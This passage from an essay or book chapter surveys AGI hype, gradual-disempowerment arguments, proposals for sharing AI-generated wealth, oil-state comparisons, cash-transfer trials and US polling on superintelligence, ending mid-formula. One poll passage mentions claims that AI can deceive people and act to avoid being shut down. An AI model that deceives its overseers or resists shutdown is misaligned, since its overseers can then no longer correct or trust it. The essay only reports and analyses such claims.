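In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) explains why such promises can last. In what he calls deep hype, the promise is so vague and distant that people can hardly check it. Ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints, since people can find out whether, for example, a drug such as insulin works. He identifies two groups of uncertainties that sustain deep hype. The first is about AGI itself, including what it is, what it is for, when it will arrive and what it will be worth. The second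 is about its effects on government, the economy, international relations, ethics and human survival. Investors and founders fill these gaps with what he calls sociotechnical fictions, imagined technologies that people take seriously because they come from scientists and engineers. These fictions attract money, which makes them more believable.

Some arithmetic supports him. If an investor thinks a company has a 1 per cent chance of becoming worth $50 trillion, Altman's 2021 figure for the value of all American companies, the investor can value it at $500 billion even if it would otherwise be worthless. O'Sullivan reports that some estimates value OpenAI at about that much. Nobody can refute the 1 per cent estimate, because it has no date.

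The term "deep hype" fits promises of abundance and cosmic settlement well, but not dated forecasts of what AI can do, which can be checked. Altman's prediction for 2026 came true, but Good's guess of 1978 did not. Belsunces Gonçalves also says the promoters of AGI reject democratic regulation. Andreessen does, but Amodei asks for higher taxes and legal limits, and some longtermists want treaties.

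The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms is easier to test. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and they remained more worried about the present harms. People can worry about both at once, but research budgets and legislators' time are limited, and the experiments did not measure those. The record on policy is mixed. Most of the European Union's AI Act covers present uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 ended the firm duties on large developers that O'Sullivan complained about.

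O'Sullivan's account of motives is harder to check. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire them all. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that companies talk about saving humanity when it helps them and stop when it threatens their profits. The episode does show that financial pressure overcame the board's oversight. But if both talking about saving humanity and stopping count as evidence of a bid for power, nothing a company did could count against the theory. Personal sacrifices are better evidence of motive. Mudd mentions Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in 2026 after warning that many of the people building advanced AI believe it could kill everyone within a decade. Quitting a well-paid job suggests that a person sincerely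 holds a belief, though not that the belief is correct.

Motives also do not settle whether a warning is true. A company that sells flood defences profits from fear of floods, but its warnings may still be correct. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, take a more defensible position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take the long-term risks seriously but object that extreme predictions, hopeful or gloomy, make it harder to govern the systems that exist.

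Alexander Thomas, a critic of transhumanism, applies the charge to up-wing politics in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*. The contrast between up-wing and down-wing politics goes back to FM-2030's *UpWingers*. In his account, up-wingers offer a utopia so abstract that it leaves out who will bear its burdens, and their real programme is hierarchy, exit and scale, under billionaires with growing connections to governments. Down-wingers look for freedom in a humbler relationship with other living things, unlike Fukuyama, who defends human nature as something special.

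Thomas's description fits Yarvin and Thiel closely but not Hughes, who wants more technology and much more democracy. An up-down axis groups Hughes with Yarvin and places the Pope near the ecological radicals, although Hughes and the Pope would agree more with each other about who should control AI companies.

Refusing to discuss the long-term future would also leave it to the people these critics distrust. Transformer quotes Joshua Achiam, then head of mission alignment at OpenAI, who wrote in 2025 that the left had "completely abdicated their role" in the subject. Achiam worked for one of the companies in question, but his point stands, because if predictions about superintelligence are a source of power, other people need predictions and plans of their own.

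### Transformation at the speed of institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer critics a position that rejects both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of things as they are. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence, partly because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's finding that its staff could use none of the evaluations that models designed is consistent with this.

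The history of electricity gives some support to the view that AI will spread slowly. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories made their largest gains from electricity in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt them around small motors. If AI spreads in a similar way, governments will have time to try reforms, see what goes wrong and correct it, as Popper wanted. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan therefore recommend reforming institutions now, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI.

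The comparison with electricity may fail in two ways. Factory owners had to persuade managers and retrain workers, but a new company that used AI for nearly everything would have few managers or workers and could take customers from slower rivals. Criminals and hostile governments can also use new capabilities without waiting for hospitals or ministries to reorganise, so some of AI's dangers could arrive sooner than its benefits, which depend on institutions adapting.

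## Whether people keep power when their labour is not needed

Most of these programmes promise that everyone will live well once machines do most of the work. Altman proposed paying people from company shares and Goertzel from taxes, while Musk has not explained how this would work. Each promise relies on a government or a group of owners continuing to pay people it no longer needs. Two arguments from 2025 give reasons to doubt that the payments would continue.

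### Why governments and companies look after people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of society without any machine seizing it. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or refusing to buy, but more because none of these systems can run without people. About 60 per cent of American GDP has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, so firms have to make what workers want to buy. States need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police officers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

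If AI does the work better, companies and governments no longer depend on people to do it. A firm that keeps humans in charge loses customers to one that does not. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to want educated citizens, and robot police do not refuse orders. Companies can also use the profits from replacing people to lobby against laws that would stop them. Nobody has to plan any of this, and it could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

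Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people could lose economic power. In relative disempowerment, the milder one, people grow richer but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to buy necessities in a society that looks wealthy. Redistribution by the state would replace lost wages but may not prevent disempowerment, because the state would gain power over people who depend on its money and whose taxes it no longer needs.

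Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies invest in people who bring in taxes or profits, or who can threaten their hold on power. Most parents would still want a human teacher for their children after AGI, for example, but a government that gained nothing from educated workers would have less reason to pay for schools. They call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that keeps many people poor in countries rich in oil or minerals. They expect rivalry between countries to make it worse, because a country that taxed its AI companies to pay a basic income might fall behind one that did not.

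Both arguments overstate how much power people get from their labour. Slave owners needed their slaves, and migrants do most of the work in Qatar but cannot vote. Work gives people power only if they can withhold it. People have also gained power while paying little tax. India gave every adult the vote in 1950, when fewer than one person in a hundred paid income tax. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) point out that nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, especially the old. This is only partly reassuring, since today's workers support pensioners partly because they expect to be old themselves, and full automation would remove those workers.

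The arguments also assume that AI will come to do nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption those scenarios share. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan deny that AI has any built-in tendency to replace labour, and propose research on systems that make teams of people more capable. Drago and Laine also want such systems, to keep people useful for longer. Firms will buy these systems only while a person with AI does better work for the money than AI alone.

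People have not lost their bargaining power yet. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, describes the wider economy as "almost remarkably unchanged" despite rapid progress in AI agents. He expects the effects to appear in wages before they appear in employment.

### What oil states show

Oil gives a government income that depends little on its people's work, so oil states are the nearest thing to a test of these arguments. Drago and Laine compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, using research by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle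 keeps the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that autocrats share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did during a long rebellion in the south. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would work after AGI, because surveillance and autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless. A ruler can also share wealth without sharing power. Omanis live far longer than their grandparents did but cannot vote the sultan out. Kuwaitis pay no income tax, and their elected parliament was unusually assertive for the Gulf until the emir suspended it in May 2024 for up to four years.

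Norway is the main counter-example. Its sovereign wealth fund, which invests the state's oil income, was worth more than $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote in 2025, or over $300,000 per Norwegian. But Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. The finding is encouraging for today's democracies, but Norway does not test what would happen in a world without work, because Norwegians still do most of the work there and only about 30 per cent of the state's revenue comes from oil.

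In Alaska, a public fund built from oil revenue has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, and the state has no income tax. Alaska is still a democracy, although federal law would protect its elections in any case. But in 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which cut each cheque from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The state's Supreme Court upheld the cut the following year, ruling that legislators must approve the dividend annually like other spending, so Alaskans collectively own the fund but have no individual right to its income.

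Statistics across many countries are less clear than these cases. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied 168 countries from 1800 to 2006 and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took control of their oil from foreign companies and started keeping most of the profits. If they are right, the effect depends on who collects the money. Either way, a democracy can survive oil wealth, and the outcome depends heavily on the institutions that exist when the money arrives.

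Drago and Laine suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes to see whether AI is pushing ordinary countries in the same direction. In 2022 that share averaged 11.5 per cent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. If it climbs towards the 30 per cent that Norway gets from oil, or the 75 per cent that Saudi Arabia does, governments will depend less on their people.

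### How much sharing would be enough?

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of capital 40. AI then cuts labour's share to 10 per cent. The government has set up a public fund that owns 20 per cent of all capital and pays its income to everyone. If Y is output, ℓ labour's share and f the fund's share of capital, people receive

Y × [ℓ + f(1 − ℓ)].

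If output doesn't change, people receive 10 in wages and 0.2 × 90 = 18 from the fund, a total of 28. They recover their old income of 60 only when output reaches about 214.

| | Output | Wages | Public fund | Private owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| After AI, same output | 100 | 10 | 18 | 72 |
| After AI, output 214 | 214 | 21 | 39 | 154 |
| After AI, output 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 180 | 720 |

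If labour's share fell all at once, output would take about 26 years to reach 214 at 3 per cent growth and eight years at 10 per cent. The fund would have to own about 56 per cent of all capital to make up the loss immediately. If wages disappeared altogether, a fund that owned 20 per cent of all capital would make up the loss only when output reached 300.

The last row of the table shows the kind of future that company heads promise. People are almost five times as rich as before, though private owners are 18 times as rich. It is also an example of relative disempowerment, because people's share of all income falls from 60 per cent to 28 per cent, however large the economy becomes. Their share of the money available to bid for land, or for anything else that machines cannot multiply, therefore falls by more than half. So does their share of the money that could be spent on lawyers, newspapers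 and election campaigns.

The example is deliberately simple. Many workers own homes and pensions, so they would receive some of the income the example gives to private owners, and owners reinvest much of what they earn instead of spending it. The example also assumes the fund would not affect output, though financing it might discourage investment. On the table's assumptions, people would receive 19 per cent of output if the fund owned 10 per cent of capital and 28 per cent if it owned 20 per cent, so doubling the fund would leave them better off unless it reduced output by about a third.

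### Cash, shares or control

Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control they give people over the machines that produce the income. These differences matter most if a government or the owners later become hostile.

| Proposal | What each person would have | Who would control the capital | How people could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Regular cash | Private owners, under the law | The government cuts the payments |
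| AI dividend | Cash from a tax on AI companies or a public stake in them | Mostly the companies | The government cuts the rate, or competition wipes out the profits |
| Public wealth fund | Cash or free services paid for by the fund | The state, as a shareholder | The government spends the income on something else |
| Universal basic capital | Shares in their own name | Citizens, as shareholders | They sell the shares, or the government seizes them |
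| Open global investment | Whatever shares they can afford | Shareholders around the world | The host government seizes the companies |

A fund that owns shares can still collect dividends if a company moves abroad, whereas a tax on local business may lose that revenue. Universal basic capital also lets citizens vote at shareholders' meetings without going through the state. Trammell and Ho extend the idea to "kill switches", devices that would let each citizen shut down some of the machines, much as workers now strike. They admit that badly designed ones would be immensely dangerous. Blackmailers or hackers could also use a working switch, and a government strong enough to ignore its citizens could probably remove it.

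People could buy shares with a basic income, but Trammell and Ho argue that many would save too little if the government left the choice to them, because they grew up in a world where they could live by working. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone, including those who own nothing, from a few very rich people with armies of drones.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, had drawn more than 400 responses by June. Its main proposal is a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies and in other firms that use AI. This is better than a dividend from AI companies alone, because if competition makes AI cheap, the profits will go to whoever uses it well. According to The Decoder, the paper also proposes higher taxes on companies' AI earnings and on the capital gains of top earners, trials of a four-day week at full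 pay, and treating access to AI as a basic necessity, like literacy or electricity.

Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* supports the fund on the grounds that wealth will go mostly to people who "own the robots". In *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, Nicastro (2026) notes that OpenAI does not specify where the fund's money would come from. Altman's 2021 proposal did, through a levy on large companies. Nicastro also argues that the taxes would slow innovation, and that American governments cannot be trusted with more capital when state and local pension plans are $1.48 trillion in debt. Those debts arose largely because governments promised pensions without setting aside enough to pay for them. A fund that pays out only what it earns cannot build up such debts, although politicians could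 still raid it, as Alaska shows.

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, assesses eleven policies on whether each would give people agency and democratic power, protect their welfare, be feasible, and hold up across different economic futures. Testing agency separately from welfare is useful because a generous basic income could protect people's welfare without giving them agency and democratic power. Google DeepMind also published a research paper with the same title, which covers 24 measures and recommends beginning with a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy. Its ratings come from an automated method that uses several software agents. They are a systematic way to compare arguments, but not evidence of what the measures would do.

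A negative income tax pays a fixed amount to people who earn nothing and reduces the payment as earnings rise. If the full payment is $12,000 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000, and payments end at $24,000. The paper calls its strategy "least regret" because the scheme is useful whether AI destroys few jobs or many. If nobody earned anything, everyone would receive the full payment, and the scheme would become a basic income, with all of that policy's weaknesses.

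Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) studied how several combinations of faster growth, job losses and a higher share of income for capital would affect American federal debt. They also think that policies that suit many different futures would be especially valuable. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly proposes acting in stages, starting with more generous unemployment insurance and turning to basic income, public funds or shared equity only if joblessness reaches unprecedented levels. Waiting is dangerous because a government would be asking the owners of AI for the largest transfer in history when those owners least needed everyone else.

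Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave AGI development to companies but encourage people worldwide to buy shares in them. Governments would set safety rules, corporate governance would be stronger, owners would have more protection against confiscation, and countries could add international agreements where possible. Bostrom describes the model as close to present arrangements and proposes it without great conviction. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* explains that he expects it to be robust because property rights have been tested for a long time, unlike newly invented institutions.

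The model would give other countries a reason not to sabotage the leading companies, but it does little for people without savings. The poorest half of the world owns about 2 per cent of all wealth, so if everyone invested everything they had, that half would own about 2 per cent of the companies. Property rights also depend on a state to uphold them. Investors in Próspera thought they had fifty years of legal stability, but Honduras repealed the law that created the zone in 2022.

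Taxes would have to change no matter who pays. RAND, an American research organisation, ran 26 crisis games with officials, business leaders and experts between April 2025 and May 2026. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that players saw income tax revenue shrinking as the need for public spending surged, and feared that a few AI companies could gain control of politics. The games record what informed people worry about and cannot predict what would happen. RAND recommends that countries coordinate their taxes on AI to stop capital from moving abroad. This would partly address Drago and Laine's fear of competition between states, but would not by itself give anything to countries without AI companies. The economist Anton Korinek considers sharing income between countries the most severe challenge of all.

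Mint's *Safety net cue* reports that Anthropic has committed 5 per cent of its shares to a "public benefit fund", and that Musk intends to give every American child one share in SpaceX. Such gifts may help many people, but if everyone's income came from them, it would depend on the owners continuing to be generous. Trammell and Ho call this situation a philanthropic equilibrium, and they know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

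### What cash trials found

Researchers have tested cash payments far more thoroughly than any kind of shared ownership. In the largest American trial, which Altman helped to fund, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020. A comparison group of 2,000, chosen at random from the same pool, received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and her colleagues reported in 2024 that those on $1,000 were two percentage points less likely to work and worked about 1.3 hours a week less. Excluding the payments, their income was about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's. They spent most of the freed time on leisure. Their stress fell in the first year, but the improvement faded in the second.

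In Finland, 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people received €560 a month in 2017 and 2018 and kept it if they found a job. From November 2017 to October 2018 they worked 78 days on average, six more than a comparison group of other unemployed people. The government imposed stricter conditions on the comparison group in 2018, so the payments may not explain the whole gap. Recipients rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 for the comparison group, although fewer than a third of the people surveyed replied.

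The charity GiveDirectly is running a longer trial in 295 Kenyan villages. Adults in 44 villages are receiving about 75 US cents a day for 12 years. Some of the other villages received the same daily amount for two years, some received a single large payment, and 100 received nothing. After about two years, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found that recipients worked no less in total but had moved from wage labour into their own businesses. In Alaska, Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce the number of people in work but raised part-time employment by 1.8 percentage points.

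These results are good evidence against the fear that modest payments make most people idle, but much weaker evidence about a world without jobs. Every recipient could add to the money by working, and most lived among people who did. The sums were too small to live on comfortably, and a trial with 1,000 recipients cannot raise rents as a national scheme might. Above all, nobody used the payments to control recipients. A charity has no elections to win, but a government that provided everyone's whole income could threaten to stop paying its critics.

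In the American trial, David Broockman and colleagues found that three years of payments made little difference to whether recipients took part in politics. Older evidence is more worrying. After the textile mill that employed most of the Austrian village of Marienthal closed in 1929, researchers who lived there found that the unemployed borrowed fewer library books and dropped out of political organisations, though they had more free time than ever. But they were also poor and ashamed of being out of work, and people with a secure income in a society without jobs might be neither. No trial has yet separated the effects of losing work from those of losing money across a whole community.

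### Which ideologies the evidence supports

The comparison with Norway supports techno-progressives more than the other groups. They want strong democratic institutions in place before great wealth arrives, and the countries that had such institutions before they found oil did best. Their main remedy, public provision, is also the one that would make people dependent on the state. A guaranteed income set by each year's budget would be as easy to cut as Alaska's dividend, so techno-progressives would have reason to put it in a constitution or give people the assets outright.

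The output example supports the post-capitalist fear that rich owners could resist redistribution. But state ownership has a poor record where the state needs nothing from its people. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil became dangerous to democracy when governments took it over. Common ownership would have to give citizens real control of the machines, and Srnicek and Williams left open how it would do that.

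Libertarians warned against dependence on the state, but exit, their own alternative, does little for people with nothing to sell. Universal basic capital would suit their principles better than a basic income, because it gives everyone property and then leaves them alone. It would also answer G. A. Cohen's objection that people who own only themselves need others' permission to live. But it would require a very large initial transfer, which most libertarians would call theft.

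Nick Land and Kulveit describe much the same process, in which competition gradually removes people from the economy, though only Land welcomes it. Rulers in Oman and Equatorial Guinea made very different choices with similar wealth, which counts against Land's belief that politics can only delay the process. The comparison does little to support the case for a single supreme authority, however. A machine that could do everything itself would have no practical reason to look after its subjects, who would depend entirely on its having good goals.

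People's current bargaining power is a second reason to agree to share power before anyone has won, as the pluralists propose. Workers can still strike and governments still need their taxes, so people can bargain now for ownership that they might later depend on others to grant. Among the company heads' plans, the levy Altman proposed in 2021 would use that bargaining power better than Musk's universal high income, which would give people a payment but no share in the robots that fund it.

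## Who has the right to decide

Workers and taxpayers can still bargain over who will own the machines, but hardly anyone has had a say in whether companies should build them. A single company could create a superintelligence and choose its goals without asking anyone else. Defenders of such choices appeal to the consent of those affected, their freedom to leave, the knowledge of experts in an emergency, or the interests of beings who do not exist yet.

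### Consent, exit, emergency and posterity

Techno-progressives rely on the consent of the governed, usually given through elections. So do post-capitalists who want citizens to set the goals of a planned economy. The losers of an election normally accept the result because they could win the next one. They lose that reason when a decision is permanent, so many constitutions require more than a bare majority to amend them.

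It is also hard to say whose consent counts. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that if everyone a decision might affect should have a say in it, nearly everyone in the world should vote on nearly everything. That conclusion is easier to accept for superintelligence, which could affect everyone, than for a parking charge. American companies lead the field, but Americans are only about 4 per cent of the world's population.

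Libertarians accept that a community may live by strange rules if its members can leave, but nobody can leave a planet where someone else has released a superintelligence. The freedom to leave can therefore justify a charter city, but not a race to build a superintelligence. Even Nozick allowed people to prohibit very risky activities, provided they compensated the people they stopped.

Supporters of a single authority usually appeal to expertise in an emergency. David Estlund, an American philosopher, calls the step from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy", because knowing better than other people does not by itself give anyone a right to command them. Emergencies are the most plausible exception. The Roman Republic appointed dictators for particular tasks, normally for no more than six months. The office was reasonably safe while other officials made the appointment and dictators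 left when their terms ended, but nobody could make a singleton step down. A company's claim to emergency power is even weaker if its own work creates the emergency.

Successionists, and some people who want humanity to settle the galaxies, invoke future beings, who might outnumber the living many times over. Those beings cannot vote or correct the people who speak for them, so rival ideologies can all claim their support. Sutton invokes them when he welcomes machine successors, while MacAskill does so when he argues for a long reflection.

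Derek Parfit pointed out in 1984 that our choices affect who will exist. A digital mind that nobody creates has no grounds for complaint, but people who inherit a ruined planet or an irremovable ruler might have some. The interests of future people are therefore a stronger reason to limit what the living may do than to create any particular successor. Utilitarians who think that adding happy lives makes the world better would disagree. Wales considers future people in a modest way that still respects the consent of the living. Its Future Generations Commissioner advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions but cannot overrule them.

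Nick Land needs none of these grounds, because he thinks competition will settle the matter whatever anyone has a right to.

### What Americans say they would accept

In October 2025, an appeal whose signatories included five Nobel laureates called for a ban on superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. At the same time, the organiser, the Future of Life Institute, released Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October. Respondents first read that superhuman AI would far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

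The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 30 per cent of respondents thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and a further 34 per cent would allow it only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes people who were undecided and people content to let companies develop it through normal business processes.

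Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on the alternatives a poll question offers. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67 per cent of 1,509 adults surveyed in the summer of 2025 favoured a temporary pause until stronger regulations were in place, and 16 per cent opposed it. The question attributed the idea to "some experts". In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68 per cent supported the bill, including 63 per cent of Republicans.

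Far fewer people chose to stop AI development when they could also choose to slow it down. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents four options that same month. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. So a large majority of Americans wants more caution, but only about three in ten clearly prefer a halt or a permanent ban to milder measures.

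Letting people answer "not sure" seems to have little effect on how many say AI is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) recorded 63, 19 and 2 per cent in February, with 16 per cent unsure. The polls were seven months apart, but the undecided seem to come mostly from people who would otherwise accept the present pace or a faster one.

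Americans do not want founders to make the decision. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Anthropic's own survey of 51,993 people, which YouGov conducted in late 2025, found that only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about how to build and use AI, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*. Respondents to a Bryson Gillette poll most often chose international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, then national regulators, with the companies fourth. This gives experts some popular support as advisers or regulators under the law, a much smaller role than believers in a machine ruler have in mind. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters in a Fox News poll favoured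 a careful approach but agreed little on who should regulate AI.

Company staff might answer that the public does not understand what is coming, and they do expect much more from AI than the public does. For a comparison that Anthropic published in October 2026, Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults in August, and 1,334 Anthropic employees answered an internal poll. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 91 per cent of staff but 39 per cent of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A second survey, of 7,613 adults in September, put the public's figure at 44 per cent.

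About a quarter of Anthropic's staff and a similar share of the public think AI can already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. Nine in ten staff expect this by 2027, against 38 per cent of the public. The staff may well be right about the pace, since they see new models first, but they also work for a company whose value depends on such expectations. The survey measured forecasts, not whether the public would consent to what the staff expect.

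Better-informed people may not be more willing either. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 79 per cent of people who scored highest on a quiz about AI's abilities called possible human extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of those who scored lowest. But the quiz counted as correct the answers that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so people who were already worried would tend to score well. People who work in AI leaned the other way, with 52 per cent supporting unrestricted development. They know more about AI than most people, but they also stand to gain more from it. In a 2025 Pew survey, more than three quarters of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 per cent of the public, according to WSOC-TV's *Everyday Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the experts*.

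Americans are also unusually worried about AI. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans, so an American majority cannot speak for humanity.

People are less enthusiastic about remaking the body than about medicine. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83 per cent called curing diseases a good reason to build expert-level AI. For superhuman AI, 58 per cent thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build it, and 53 per cent thought that expanding human capabilities and consciousness was. Part of the difference is probably because people fear superhuman AI more than expert-level AI.

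Older Pew surveys asked about the goals themselves. In 2013, 56 per cent of about 2,000 adults said they would not want treatments that let them live to 120, and 38 per cent said they would. In 2021, 56 per cent of about 10,000 thought widespread use of brain chips to improve thinking would be bad for society, while 13 per cent thought it would be good. Transhumanists can claim wide support for curing disease, but the evidence of support for much longer lives or enhanced brains is far weaker.

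### Transhumanists at the ballot box

Some transhumanists have sought public support through elections. Zoltan Istvan founded the US Transhumanist Party in October 2014 and toured the country in a bus shaped like a coffin to campaign against death. The party reached 1,000 members in July 2018, of whom 704 could vote in the United States. None of its presidential candidates in 2016, 2020 or 2024 appeared on the ballot in any state. Its first choice for 2020, Johannon Ben Zion, left in June 2020 because he found his techno-progressive beliefs incompatible with the party.

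Istvan then turned to larger parties, running as a Libertarian, a Republican and, from 2025, a Democratic candidate for governor of California. He campaigned on basic income, AI and household robots but withdrew before the 2026 primary because he was not competitive.

| Candidate or party | Election | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Karran, UK Transhumanist Party | Liverpool Walton seat, British general election, 2015 | 56 votes (0.1%) |
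| Zoltan Istvan, US Transhumanist Party | US president, 2016 | 95 write-in votes |
| Zoltan Istvan, Libertarian | Primary for governor of California, 2018 | 14,462 votes (0.2%), 15th place |
| Zoltan Istvan, Republican | Republican presidential primaries, 2020 | 0.07% |
| Party for Health Research, Germany | Federal parliament, 2021 | About 49,000 votes (0.1%) |

American and British elections put small parties at a severe disadvantage, so these totals underestimate sympathy for transhumanist ideas. Germany is a fairer test because it distributes seats in proportion to votes. The German party also avoided talk of posthumans and asked only for more research into treatments for the diseases of old age, but it won just one vote in a thousand. People may want such treatments without thinking them more important than taxes or schools.

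No transhumanist movement has yet won a mandate to change society. Transhumanists who won office stood for ordinary parties. Natasha Vita-More won a local seat in Los Angeles with the Greens in 1992, on a transhumanist platform, and resigned after a year because she found the party too focused on the environment. Giuseppe Vatinno entered Italy's parliament in 2012 for a party that campaigned mainly against corruption.

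### What AI-assisted deliberation can settle

Polls and elections mostly record opinions that people formed without much discussion. Some researchers hope AI can help large groups think questions through together. Google DeepMind named one such system after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in free and reasoned discussion.

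Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described the "Habermas Machine" in *Science* in October 2024, after trials with more than 5,700 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed members the winner of this simulated election and revised it in response to their criticism. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, and a trial with about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population gave similar results.

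The rise in agreement suggests that some people changed their minds and that the machine did more than find acceptable wording. But nothing depended on the outcome, and the researchers trained the system to write statements people would endorse, not to check whether they were true. The questions also came from ordinary politics, where a later parliament can reverse a mistake. People may also be reluctant to take part. In a 2025 experiment with 1,850 Germans, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that participants were less willing to join a discussion if AI would run it.

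Anthropic tried something closer to the question of who should control AI. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants used Polis, the software that Taiwan had used in its dispute over Uber, and submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis found two groups among them. To pick out the statements that both accepted, the organisers used a score that, leaving out a small correction, multiplies the share of each group that agrees:

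C = a₁ × a₂.

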